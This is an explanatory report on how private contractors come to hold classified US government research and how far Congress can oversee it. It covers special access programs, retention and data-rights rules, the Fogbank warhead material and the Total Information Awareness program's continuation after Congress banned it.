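# Secret Research Held by Private Contractors, and What Congress Can Know About It

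## Who does secret research, and who is meant to watch it

The United States government pays private companies to do much of its classified research, which is research that officials have formally marked as secret because its release could harm national security. The companies hire the scientists, run the laboratories and write the reports. Congress approves the money and must check how agencies and their contractors use it, though most members never see the work. The arrangement developed around aircraft, missiles and satellites, and now includes frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

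A small example is a program that began in fiscal 2009, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, paid for studies of the aerospace weapons that foreign countries might build in the coming decades. Senator Harry Reid had apparently asked for the program, and most of the money went to one of his Nevada constituents, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), which follows government secrecy. One of the papers, a survey of high-energy laser weapons by J. Albertine of Directed Technologies, had an unclassified version and a secret one. The New York Times wrote about the program in December 2017, after it had ended. Within a month, the DIA was sending a list of the program's papers to John McCain and Jack Reed, the two senior members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose offices had asked for it, according to The War Zone's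 *Here's The List Of Studies The Military's Secretive UFO Program Funded*. The list had 38 titles, 37 of them unclassified, on subjects that ranged from metallic glasses to wormholes.

The senators got an answer years late. It listed the papers that the contractor had delivered for the agency to publish. A list like that leaves out notes, test data and whatever the authors later did with their ideas. These are also harder to ask about, because they are kept in private offices.

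### Levels, clearances and special access

Officials classify information at one of three levels: Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. A clearance means that the government has investigated a person's background and decided it can trust them with material up to one of these levels.

A clearance alone opens nothing. The holder must also have a need to know, and Maroni (1989), in *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*, a briefing for Congress by its own research service, gives the working rule: someone who already has authority over the material decides whether another person requires it for an official task. The gap between clearance and access is large. In October 2019 about 4.2 million people were eligible to see classified information, and some 1.3 million of them had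 no access to any, according to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.)

An agency that thinks the ordinary classification rules are too loose can set up a special access program. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) quotes the presidential order on classification, which defines such a program by safeguards that "exceed those normally required for information at the same classification level". Special access restricts one subject to a list of approved people, often with its own vetting, and is not a fourth level above Top Secret. The subject can be an entire bomber or one guidance system inside an otherwise open aircraft. Intelligence agencies run a parallel system called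 controlled access programs. In the late 1980s the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, counted around 200 approvals for special access programs at the Pentagon, where rank did not entitle anyone to access.

Secret programs are either acknowledged, meaning the government admits they exist but withholds the details, or unacknowledged, meaning even their existence is secret. In the 1980s, the B-2 stealth bomber was the standard example of an acknowledged program. The F-117A stealth fighter was unacknowledged until November 1988, although the press had been writing about it for years under the wrong name. The difference matters a good deal for oversight, because a member of Congress has to know that a program exists to question its cost.

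Critics have long suspected that officials give some programs special access status for convenience. Under the rules of the 1980s, a Pentagon special access program lapsed after five years unless officials renewed it. Yet in 1992 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had kept hiding their link to one technology "for reasons that were not related to national security". *DoD Special Access Records to Stay Classified at Least 40 Years*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites this finding alongside a longer record of programs that officials created improperly or failed to close. When Maroni wrote, the Pentagon maintained that special access programs were no more open to abuse than any others. She concluded that nobody could verify either side's claims from unclassified material, which seems right and is a large part of the difficulty in overseeing these programs.

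### Why companies do the work, and on what scale

Much secret research is meant to produce a machine, and the firms that will build it already employ the engineers. Contracts also let an agency buy a paper from a rare specialist, such as a warp-drive theorist, whom it would not employ permanently. The writers on the DIA's list are a fair sample. They worked at Lockheed Martin, ten universities and a number of other firms, two of which shared the writer's surname.

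A background paper for a 2011 Senate hearing observed that contract employees owe their duty to their employer and may act in its interest when that differs from the government's. It also raised the concern that senior intelligence officials often come from the large contractors and return to them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Role of Intelligence Community Contractors Questioned* reported.

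The best current measure of the system's size is the number of cleared facilities, which are company sites the government has approved for classified work. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports more than 12,500 of them, along with 5,500 classified computer systems. Officials described about 8,000 of the sites as "access elsewhere" facilities, whose staff use classified material only on government premises or at another contractor's site. Papers and equipment could remain at the other several thousand sites after a contract ends.

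The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon body, inspects these sites and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of all federal classified contracts. Its oversight includes bids and research and development (DCSA 2026). In 2023 the agency told its superiors that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry, and it finished about a third of the reviews it owed that year. It asked for up to 436 more field staff. By September 2025 the responsible Pentagon office had adopted none of the options, saying the request lacked data and a clear tie to policy requirements. GAO counted 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025, up from 3,618 two years before, and 76 new staff, though more than half of those went to headquarters. Even with full staffing, DCSA's inspectors would check safes, training, computer security and lists of who has access, not whether the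 research works or whether anyone in government still has a use for it.

Counts of people are older, dating from October 2019. ODNI classed 1.03 million of those then eligible for access to classified information as contractors, or about 24 percent. Among people eligible for Top Secret access, the share was about 36 percent. Both figures are probably low, since another 316,000 people were in a category that mostly does not separate employees from contractors. The figures also include guards, translators and software staff as well as scientists, so they give only a rough sense of how much the government relies on companies for secret work in general.

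Spending is the least clear measure. Congress gave the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and the other national agencies, $78.1 billion in fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The Military Intelligence Program, which serves the armed forces in the field, received $30.9 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*, bringing the total to $109 billion. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $81.9 billion for the national program, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). It also requested $50 billion for the military program, an increase of more than 60 percent. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* attributes the increase only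 to "strategic priorities".

These totals are a poor guide to spending on secret research. They include salaries and the cost of running satellites. They also leave out secret weapons development that is not intelligence work, and some drone programs, as UA.News' *Pentagon announces $30.9bn US military intelligence budget* noted. Neither office publishes a breakdown, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the money reaches companies, let alone how much pays for research.

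### What stays with the company

Contractor inheritance here means that a company comes to hold research, along with its staff, records or legal rights, or keeps it after the program that paid for it has ended or moved. It takes three forms, which call for different remedies.

In one form of secret research, the firm keeps its knowledge from the agency that paid for the work. GAO was able to describe one such case publicly. Between 1991 and 1993 the CIA paid about $1 million for research by Lawrence Farwell, the developer of "Brain Fingerprinting", a test that reads electrical responses in the brain to tell whether a person recognizes details of a crime. In 1993 the agency asked a panel of independent researchers to check the method, but they could not determine whether it was valid because Farwell would not hand over the algorithm. He also refused when the FBI asked for details of all his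 tests. The CIA stopped paying, but Farwell kept the method. GAO's *Investigative Techniques* (2001) reports that he later approached the Secret Service, demonstrated the test to the FBI in 1999 and used it on a convicted murderer in Iowa in 2000.

In another form, the firm keeps the rights. Data rights are the contract terms that govern what the government may do with technical data or software a contractor produces. A company can deliver every page under terms that stop the agency from passing those pages to a competitor. Farwell made this kind of claim when he told the CIA and the FBI that his information was proprietary. What the CIA could have done about his refusal depends on whether its contract entitled it to the algorithm, which is a separate question. An agency can demand delivery of information it has a right to, but if it has the papers without the rights, it has to buy those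 rights or do without them.

The firm may also keep the work itself under a new sponsor. One agency stops paying, another starts, and the same people carry on in the same building under a different program name. This happened with parts of the Pentagon data-mining effort that the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* examined. In such cases the work continues, but the committee that thought it had closed the program loses track of it.

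### The committees and their tools

Six congressional committees do most of the oversight. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the annual law that authorizes defense programs. The defense subcommittees of the two Appropriations Committees supply the money. The House and Senate Intelligence Committees oversee the intelligence agencies. Special access programs for weapons are reported to the armed services and appropriations panels, so the members of Congress who hear about a secret aircraft may be quite different from those who hear about a secret satellite. Other committees sometimes step in, as when a subcommittee of Senate Homeland Security held the 2011 hearing on intelligence contractors.

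According to Maroni, in 1989 the chairmen and senior minority members of the four defense panels could see all the Pentagon's special access data. Other members of Congress had to apply through a chairman. The Pentagon made the final decision, though it rarely refused a panel member who had the chairman's support. A few committee staff were cleared for particular programs, but none for all of them. Members' personal staff generally had no clearance.

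Congress's strongest tool is its control of money. Most of the secret detail is in a classified annex, the part of a spending or authorization bill that lists where secret money goes. In the fiscal 2026 defense agreement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, the annexes help define what counts as a "program, project, and activity", the units in which Congress hands out funds. An agency that wants to move money has to take those definitions into account. Setting rules by law is slower. The intelligence committees negotiate an authorization act that can require reports or forbid an activity. The act for fiscal 2026 became law as part of the larger defense bill, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*.

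Hearings on special access programs take place in secured rooms and leave few printed transcripts. Committees can also subpoena testimony or documents. Unlike a budget line, which goes through the agency, a subpoena can go straight to the company. Someone must still know which documents to name, and someone with the right access must read them.

GAO can examine a special access program on its own initiative or at Congress's request, and by 1989 it was looking at the B-2 and several secret missiles and aircraft. The Pentagon also has contract auditors and an inspector general with specially cleared teams. But a carve-out contract exempts all or part of a special access program from checks by the usual industrial security inspectors, and the agency must then do its own review. In 1987 those inspectors, DCSA's predecessors, looked into 101 special access programs at 607 contractor sites. According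 to the House Armed Services Committee, they found that a quarter of the contractors' special access operations had never been inspected and another quarter had been inspected once. The committee also said that a "significant number" of programs were illegitimate or unknown to the people meant to police them. A Pentagon official called that last finding "completely wrong", but the Secretary of Defense soon approved 40 of 42 recommendations for reform.

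### Three tests

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A company that holds secret research is accountable to Congress for it only if Congress knows the work exists, can understand it, and can act on what it understands. A program may meet some of these conditions but not others.

Knowing that secret work exists depends partly on knowing what it is called. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Review of Special Access Program Request* notes that Reid's letter about the DIA program called it the Advanced Aerospace Threat and Identification Program, while the contract was titled Advanced Aerospace Weapon System Application Program. The agency wrote the review after Reid sought special access status for the program in 2009, and it found no adequate justification. Had it granted that status, the staff who asked for the list nine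 years later might have waited much longer.

More briefings do not necessarily help Congress understand secret research. When Senator Charles Grassley asked about Brain Fingerprinting in 2001, GAO collected the opinions of four agencies and three scientists but said it had not tried to determine whether the technique was valid. The discussion still did not include the algorithm that the CIA's panel had needed eight years earlier.

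Members of Congress who want to act on a secret program need votes, and they will struggle to find them if they may not describe the program to colleagues. Congress can also cut a program's budget, but this only hurts a program that still needs money. A company that has finished its study and kept the staff and files may not need any.

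## How a company comes to hold secret research

Suppose the Air Force wants an infrared sensor that can pick out a small drone against warm ground, and does not want other countries to learn its range. It hires a company to develop one. The company here is invented, but the rules it would have to follow are real. Most of them are in the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for firms that handle classified information. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.)

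### The life of a classified contract

The security rules apply from the first request for bids that contains anything classified. They cover any contract, license, agreement or grant for which a company needs classified information, even when the document itself is unclassified. Before the company can see such information, it needs a facility clearance, which is a finding that the company itself, as distinct from its employees, can be trusted. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a clearance, because it cannot apply on its own. Officials then look at who owns and runs the company and whether foreigners have influence over it. If the company wants to keep classified papers in its own building, officials must also approve the storage.

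The contract comes with a security specification that lists which parts of the work are secret. For the sensor, the detection range might be Secret while the weight and housing shape are unclassified. Only a government official can decide that information is secret in the first place, and the agency has the final say on what the specification means, but the firm's engineers apply it to everything they write. An engineer who puts the detection range into a new test report must mark the report Secret and add a name and the source of the marking. This gives company staff a good deal of influence over what becomes secret in practice, especially when the specification is vague and marking too much feels safer than marking too little. A firm that thinks a marking is wrong can challenge it, and can appeal to an interagency panel if the agency hasn't answered after 120 days.

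The firm will probably buy some of the sensor's parts from other companies, perhaps the detector chip from one and the software from another. It may share classified information with a supplier that has the right clearance and needs the information for the job. A supplier that receives classified papers or hardware must also have approved storage. The Air Force normally has no contract with these suppliers and deals with them only through the firm, even though they end up with some of the knowledge it paid for.

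Knowledge moves less easily to the rest of the government. Under the eCFR rules on disclosure, a contractor may not give one agency's classified information to another, even if the contractor generated it, unless the agency that controls the classification agrees. If the Navy later asks the firm for a similar sensor, the engineers may know that they solved the problem two years ago and be unable to say so. The Navy could then pay to have the same work done again.

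The contract's list of deliverables determines what the Air Force gets at the end. The list might include a prototype, a final report and a set of drawings. Failed designs, raw test data and laboratory notebooks stay at the firm unless they are on the list. The firm can usually tell the public that it has a contract, roughly what the contract is for and how much it is worth. It cannot disclose the value if doing so would reveal the level of effort in a sensitive field of research. It needs approval before disclosing almost anything else about the work, including unclassified details.

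When the contract is complete, the firm must return everything the government lent it and everything it owed the government. Unless the agency objects, it may keep copies for two years. To keep them longer it has to give a reason, and the manual accepts five:

- the firm needs the material for its essential records;
- the material is patentable or proprietary data that belongs to the firm;
- it will help the firm's own independent research;
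- it will help the government on other contracts, existing or prospective;
- the firm will transfer it to another active contract.

The second and third of these serve the company directly, so a contractor can inherit secret research without anyone breaking or bending a rule. A firm can ask to keep secret papers because they are useful to its own research, and the agency can agree. If the agency refuses, the firm must destroy the classified material it received or produced, unless the agency wants it back. A firm that loses its clearance must return all its classified material or dispose of it as officials direct.

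A firm's request to keep classified material also determines how much the government knows about what the firm still holds. The firm normally has to list Top Secret papers one by one, but for Secret and Confidential papers it need only give a general subject and an approximate number, such as "infrared detection, about 300 documents." An official who read that entry ten years later could tell that the firm had papers on infrared detection, but not whether they included a particular test.

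The General Services Administration buys goods and services for much of the government. Its rule *Return of classified information* makes contracting officers responsible for recovering classified information when a contract ends, unless the contractor has destroyed it. Destruction also satisfies the security rules, but if the contractor destroys papers that the agency did not order during the contract, nobody has them afterwards.

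### Carve-outs

If the sensor belongs to a special access program, a carve-out may keep DCSA's inspectors away from it. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve the carve-out, and the contract's security specification identifies which parts of the contract the program's own security staff will inspect instead. DCSA may still inspect the firm's other work, but the firm may be unable to tell the inspectors about the work that was carved out.

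The exclusion is narrower than is often assumed. GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general can still audit special access programs, and the acquisition regulations still apply to them, according to The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon's Ecosystem Of Secrecy*. The main weakness is that the people who check the firm's security now work for the program that depends on the firm, so they have less reason than an outsider to report a problem that could stop the work.

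In the early 1980s, an Army program called Yellow Fruit provided security for secret missions in Central America. It worked from commercial offices a short drive from the Pentagon, and its director posed as a retired officer with a consulting firm. In 1983 an internal audit found large discrepancies in its accounts. The Army's top leaders had never heard of the program, but the auditors could trace its spending without first knowing what it did. Yellow Fruit was an operation, not a research program, but auditors can use the same approach on carve-outs.

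Records of who worked on a program don't last as long. Under DCSA's *Retention Guidelines*, which apply to special access programs where no other guidance does, the government's program office or security officer is to destroy the master list of people with access after five years. The local list at a contractor's site is to be destroyed as soon as an updated one arrives. An investigator a decade later might find the program's final report but no list of the people who could explain it.

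### When the government can make private work secret

The sensor firm might also have developed its device without a government contract. Officials could then classify information about the device only if it met a test in Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which still governs most classification. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had someone else produce it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or scientific matters relating to national security, and an official must be able to identify or describe the damage its release would do.

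For work outside a classified contract, the eCFR manual also requires that the information incorporate classified material to which the firm already had access. A sensor that engineers built with the firm's money from published physics therefore falls outside the order, however useful it might be to an enemy. If they tuned it with a secret Air Force file on the heat that foreign drones give off, the order could cover the result, provided that the government also had the necessary ownership or control. Whether it had that ownership or control can be disputed, because a firm's private project can draw on years of government work without anyone having ordered the project.

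A firm that is unsure whether information should be classified must protect it as though it were and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The firm can still label the information proprietary, unless it came from government material or from work the firm had already delivered.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition, hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. They also may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. These limits matter less than they might because the people best placed to notice a violation already have access to the information, and many of them work for the firm or the program.

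Nuclear weapons information comes under a different and much broader law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act is the basis for a category called Restricted Data, over which the Department of Energy has authority across the whole government, according to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The department can classify information even if a private person produced it without any government contract, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 1045.90*, a copy of the regulation. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must make the decision in writing and cannot delegate it, under the eCFR rules on nuclear classification, and the department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The notice need not reveal any details, but it tells the public and Congress that the department has used the power.

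An inventor who applies for a patent can face a third kind of control under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which the Patent and Trademark Office still administers (USPTO, 2025). If the head of an interested agency thinks that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office imposes a secrecy order, which stops publication and the grant of the patent. An order lasts one year, but the office can renew it each year if an agency gives notice that the national interest still requires secrecy.

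At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 patent secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The patent office had imposed 356 new orders that year, almost three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. Only 94 of the new orders were for domestic inventions containing classified information, while 145 were a milder type for technology under export control. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders, puts the total at 6,543 after fiscal 2025.

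A secrecy order leaves an invention with its owner, who may neither publish nor patent it. This can be tolerable for a defense contractor, since its main customer already knows about the invention, but a start-up that needs investors is in a much worse position. Most secrecy orders concern inventions that the government helped to pay for (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The exceptions are "John Doe" orders, which fall on private inventors with no government backing. There were 25 of these in fiscal 2023 and none in fiscal 2024, and the video gives 18 for fiscal 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) called them constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private person's speech in advance. It also asked the patent office whether any invention released from a secrecy order in 2018 had since received a patent, and the office had no record of one.

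### Who may use the results

Classification controls who may see the sensor's drawings, but the government's data rights determine what it may do with them. Under the Pentagon's standard contract terms, those rights depend mainly on who paid for development.

If the Air Force paid for all of a sensor's development, the government has unlimited rights to the drawings. It can copy them, change them and give them to a rival firm to build the next thousand sensors. The firm that developed the sensor normally keeps ownership and can go on using the design, but it can't stop the government from sharing it.

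If the Air Force and the firm both paid, the government normally gets government purpose rights. It can still give the drawings to a rival, but only for government work, so the rival may bid for the Air Force's next order but may not sell the sensor to an airline. These become unlimited rights after a period, usually five years. The funding counts as mixed even if the firm spent $19 million on a component and the contract paid directly for only $1 million of its development.

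If the firm paid for all the development, the government gets limited rights, or similar "restricted rights" for software. Government staff can read and use the drawings they have received, but they cannot give them to a rival for manufacture without the firm's permission. The few exceptions include emergency repairs and certain support contractors who promise to keep the data confidential.

In all three cases, the government has access to data on the sensor's size, connections and performance, and to the manuals for operating and maintaining it, except for any detailed manufacturing data in them. The Air Force can therefore test the sensor, use it and ask a competitor for a replacement that fits the same socket, even when it cannot show the competitor how the original works.

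Real systems usually mix these cases, because the rules apply to each component separately. The firm might have paid for the detector chip, shared the cost of the software and charged the housing to the Air Force. A rival could then get full drawings of the housing, a conditional license to the software and nothing on how to make the chip. If the sensor can't work without that chip, the government can buy the system from only one company, even though it paid for most of it.

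The government's data rights also do not help with information that the firm never had to deliver. Some contracts include a clause that lets the agency order more data for a limited time after the work is finished, traditionally three years. To use the clause, someone in the agency has to know that the data exist and have money to pay for preparing them. Secrecy adds another obstacle, because a rival company must have a clearance and a need to know as well as a license. In a special access program, there may be no second company with access, so the right to share the drawings is of little use.

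### When the company chooses the research

The sensor might instead begin as independent research and development, which a contractor chooses and runs itself. The firm pays its engineers from its own research budget and counts the expense as overhead, which it spreads over its contracts. Suppose the project costs $10 million and four-fifths of the firm's overhead falls on government contracts that reimburse its costs. The government can end up reimbursing up to $8 million. But for data rights, spending charged to overhead counts as private expense, so the government may cover most of the cost and still receive only limited rights, as if the firm had paid for everything.

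The rule exists because firms would have little incentive to try ideas that no agency had asked for if the government could pass the results to competitors. The drawback is that officials see much less of the work. The project has no program manager and usually no deliverable. Long-standing Pentagon rules require large contractors that want to recover their costs to enter their projects in a database at the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's research library, and update the entries each year. Auditors can use those entries and the accounts to check whether the firm charged the right amount, but a short project summary will rarely show what the firm learned. Congress has been concerned enough about this to restrict such spending in a law on unidentified phenomena.

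Independent research can also use secret material from an earlier contract. The manual allows the firm to ask to keep classified papers on the grounds that they would help its own projects. Its engineers then combine those papers with new work that the firm chose and no agency is expecting. The result can be classified, so outsiders cannot see it, and the agency that owns the original secret may not know enough about the result to ask for it.

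An other transaction agreement, a flexible form of federal agreement that the Pentagon uses for prototypes and has also used with AI companies, changes the terms again. Many ordinary procurement rules do not apply, including the standard terms on data rights, so the Air Force and the sensor firm have to negotiate those rights. The government could get anything from unlimited rights to almost none, depending on how carefully its official negotiates, so nobody can tell from the funding alone what it may do with the sensor. If the firm won the prototype agreement in a competition and completed the prototype successfully, the Air Force can also give it the production contract without another competition. If the official gave up the drawings at the prototype stage, the government may therefore have to do without them for the life of the system.

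The law on prototype agreements requires a clause that lets GAO examine the records if payments exceed $5 million. That access ends three years after the final payment. The requirement exempts companies that had no other agreement giving the government audit access in the previous year. Congress wrote this exemption to attract companies that dislike government accounting. As a result, GAO may have the least access to the firms newest to defense work, which officials also know least about.

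The firm must still follow security rules. The manual's definition of a classified contract covers agreements of every kind, so an other transaction agreement that involves secrets requires a cleared facility and a security specification. The Air Force may strictly control who sees the sensor but have little say over who is allowed to build it.

### What only people know

Even complete records and full rights do not guarantee that the government can repeat the work. The best-documented case is Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried on Navy submarine missiles. Workers made Fogbank in the 1980s, and the facilities that produced it closed in the 1990s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the warheads, began to refurbish the W76 in 2000, it needed more Fogbank.

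By then the NNSA no longer knew how to make the material. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained from the old facilities at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee. The NNSA had recognized the danger early and made a sensible plan to build a new facility in time for two years of trial production, practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make in case neither worked.

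The NNSA carried out each part of the plan late or incompletely. The new facility opened about a year behind schedule, after a dispute over safety rules that the warhead's program manager had no authority to settle. The pilot plant temporarily lost its funding to other warheads, but the work it completed showed that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the material. The NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, and partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record of nuclear tests.

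In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on the production problems and $23 million on the substitute, which the NNSA was pursuing again. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that was to assemble the warheads, on standby and its technicians in practice.

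People disagree about what went wrong. When a journalist cited the case as proof that the weapons complex was losing its expertise, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that the GAO report showed terrible management, not a lack of technical skill. In answers the Center published, the NNSA acknowledged that retirements had made the task harder. It added that it had since solved all the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

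Both accounts fit GAO's evidence. The lost knowledge created the risk, and poor management turned it into a year's delay. The recovery is encouraging, but conditions were good because the NNSA knew exactly what it had forgotten, still had a pilot plant and could call on several national laboratories. An agency that loses track of a small study at a private firm may have none of these advantages, and may not even know there is something to recover.

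The government owns Y-12 and hires a company to run it. The nuclear weapons laboratories work the same way, and changing the contractor there is quite different from ending the sensor contract. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006, when a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over. Triad, another consortium that includes the university, replaced it in 2018. Each time, the top managers changed, but most of the scientists kept their jobs under the new employer and worked in the same buildings with the same equipment.

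The records of the work stay too, because the Energy Department's contracts for running laboratories generally make them government property, with exceptions for some of the contractor's own files, such as certain personnel, financial and legal papers. This is close to the opposite of contractor inheritance, since the people and the papers remain with the site when the contractor leaves. The model is expensive because the government must own and maintain the site for decades, and Fogbank shows that it does not help if nobody writes the process down or trains a successor.

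### The case for leaving it with companies

The government accepts these risks because it often gets good work in return. The standard example is the U-2 spy plane of the 1950s. According to The War Zone, Kelly Johnson and a team of 28 engineers at Lockheed designed, built and flew it in eight months, and did 87 percent of the development in a single building in Burbank, California. Secrecy kept away officials, rival services and other contractors who might have wanted changes. It also made failure less damaging, because a team can try a risky idea on a secret project without ending up in the news.

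The U-2 shows what a small, expert team can do, but it is hard to say how much secrecy sped up the work. Johnson's team also had a clear goal and few people to consult, and an open project could in principle have both. The freedom to fail also has drawbacks. Timber Wind, a secret Pentagon program to develop a nuclear-powered rocket for missile defense, cost $139 million before the government canceled it. When officials declassified details in 1992, many scientists were astonished at how dangerous the design was. Outside experts could have objected much earlier if they had known about the program.

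Ownership also gives companies a reason to invest. The sensor firm is more likely to spend its own money on a better chip if it knows that the Air Force cannot give the design to a competitor. Within a single special access program, managers may keep two firms from the same industry from knowing what the other is working on, partly so that neither can take the other's trade secrets. This lets the government use both firms, when one might otherwise refuse to take part for fear of losing its secrets.

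This kind of competition works best before the government chooses a winner. Once the sensor firm has the drawings, the building cleared for secret work and the engineers who remember which designs failed, a rival starts several years behind. The Air Force can avoid this by buying the necessary rights and data at the beginning, when two or three firms still want the contract and have reason to offer a good price. After choosing a winner, it has to negotiate with the only company that can do the work.

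## How a canceled surveillance project continued under new names

Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon program to find terrorists by searching large collections of data. Congress ended it in September 2003 after a public outcry, but one of its main contractors soon resumed much of the work for an intelligence agency under a different name. Outsiders know more about this case than about most secret research because the program was public at first. Its managers gave speeches and held conferences for interested companies, so reporters could later compare its contracts with the projects that replaced it.

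### What the program was for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds the Pentagon's more speculative research. In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, it set up an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser and had played a central role in the Iran-Contra scandal. According to National Journal (2006), Poindexter and a friend, Brian Sharkey, had themselves proposed the idea to defense officials. Sharkey had once managed a similar Defense Department project, Genoa. He became an executive at Hicks & Associates, a Virginia consulting firm run by former defense and military officials.

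Poindexter thought that people planning an attack would leave traces in ordinary records, such as visa applications, car rentals and credit card payments. No single record would look suspicious, but software might recognize the combination. One set of projects would extract names, places and events from written reports and work out how they were connected. Genisys would let an analyst search many databases without knowing how each one stored its data. Genoa II would help analysts and policymakers in different agencies work through the results together. The Total Information Awareness system would join these parts into a prototype. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) lists the system's targets, which included a warning within an hour of a triggering event and patterns covering at least 90 percent of known foreign terrorist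 attacks.

Officials put the cost of Total Information Awareness at $10 million for fiscal 2003, while critics put it above $100 million. The Congressional Research Service found that the $10 million was for joining the parts into a prototype, while the 16 projects in Poindexter's office came to $137.5 million that year and $317 million over three years. The ambiguity mattered later, because someone who said that Total Information Awareness was over could mean the office, the prototype or everything that fed into it.

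Hicks won a $19 million contract for the prototype in late 2002. Six other companies received five-year contracts for Genoa II, worth up to $54 million in total, according to Route Fifty's *Air Force awards contracts worth $54 million to support antiterror work* (2002). Veridian Systems was to receive more than half of that, and Cycorp, a Texas firm, was to receive $9.9 million to build a database of knowledge about terrorism. The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, issued the Genoa II contracts on DARPA's behalf.

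The intelligence agencies were involved from early on. The main test site was at an Army intelligence command in Virginia. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) lists the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, among the bodies that were testing the tools or planned to. When Congress closed the office, agencies that already knew its work could therefore have taken it over.

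### Alarm, and a report

The columnist William Safire warned in 2002 that the government would soon hold a file on every American's purchases, emails and travel. Others doubted that the system could work. The Congressional Research Service described a hypothetical database of one million entries, 5,000 of them terrorists. It assumed that the software would flag 30 percent of the terrorists and, by mistake, 30 percent of everyone else. Investigators would then have to check 300,000 cases to find 1,500 terrorists.

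The example is weaker than it looks, because software that flags both groups at the same rate does no better than picking names at random. Computer experts cited by the research service made the point more convincingly by calculating that even a highly accurate system, applied to the whole US population, could flag about three million innocent people a year. DARPA replied that it would narrow the search first and tag people only after several different checks.

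In February 2003 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon. It required the administration to report on the program by May 20 or lose the funding, unless the president certified that a report was impracticable and that stopping the research would endanger national security. The Pentagon also needed Congress's specific approval to deploy any part of the program or transfer it to another agency. The amendment exempted military operations abroad and foreign intelligence directed at people who were not "US persons", a legal term that covers permanent residents as well as citizens. In May Wyden announced that he would object to taking up the intelligence authorization bill if it weakened the amendment's terms, according to the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization* (2003).

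The Pentagon delivered its report on time. By then it had renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness, explaining that the old name had made some people think of dossiers on citizens. It said researchers used only invented data or intelligence the government had already obtained lawfully, and it described safeguards under development, such as automatic records of who had searched for what. It listed nine programs that it said would raise serious privacy issues if used on Americans, and Genoa II was not among them.

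Congress was not reassured, and in July the Senate's defense spending bill went beyond Wyden's limits and banned research on the program altogether. Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii, the senior Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee, backed the ban, according to CBS News' *Senate Targets DoD Spy Program*. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the White House asked the Senate to remove the ban, calling the program "an important potential tool in the war on terrorism". Later that month Wyden and another senator drew attention to a project in Poindexter's office that would have let people bet online on terrorist attacks. The Pentagon dropped the project at once, and Poindexter resigned in August.

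### What section 8131 banned and allowed

House and Senate negotiators settled the final bill in September. Section 8131, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), begins by banning the use of money in "this or any other Act" for the program. It defines the program to include both of its names, "any successor program" in any federal agency, and the individual components that DARPA had developed, so the ban would still apply if the program were simply renamed or moved to another department.

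The negotiators also ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately. They let DARPA keep only the office's projects on disease outbreaks, wargames, and speech and translation. Genoa II and the prototype were not among them.

The same section exempts from the ban a program for "Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which is described in the bill's classified annex. The money was to come from the National Foreign Intelligence Program, now the National Intelligence Program. The public text does not identify the agency that would do the work, the amount it would get or any of Poindexter's projects that it would take over.

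The classified annex therefore listed amounts of money and also defined the limits of the public law's most important exception. A member of Congress who read only the public text before voting could see that something would survive, but could not tell whether it was a translation tool or the entire prototype.

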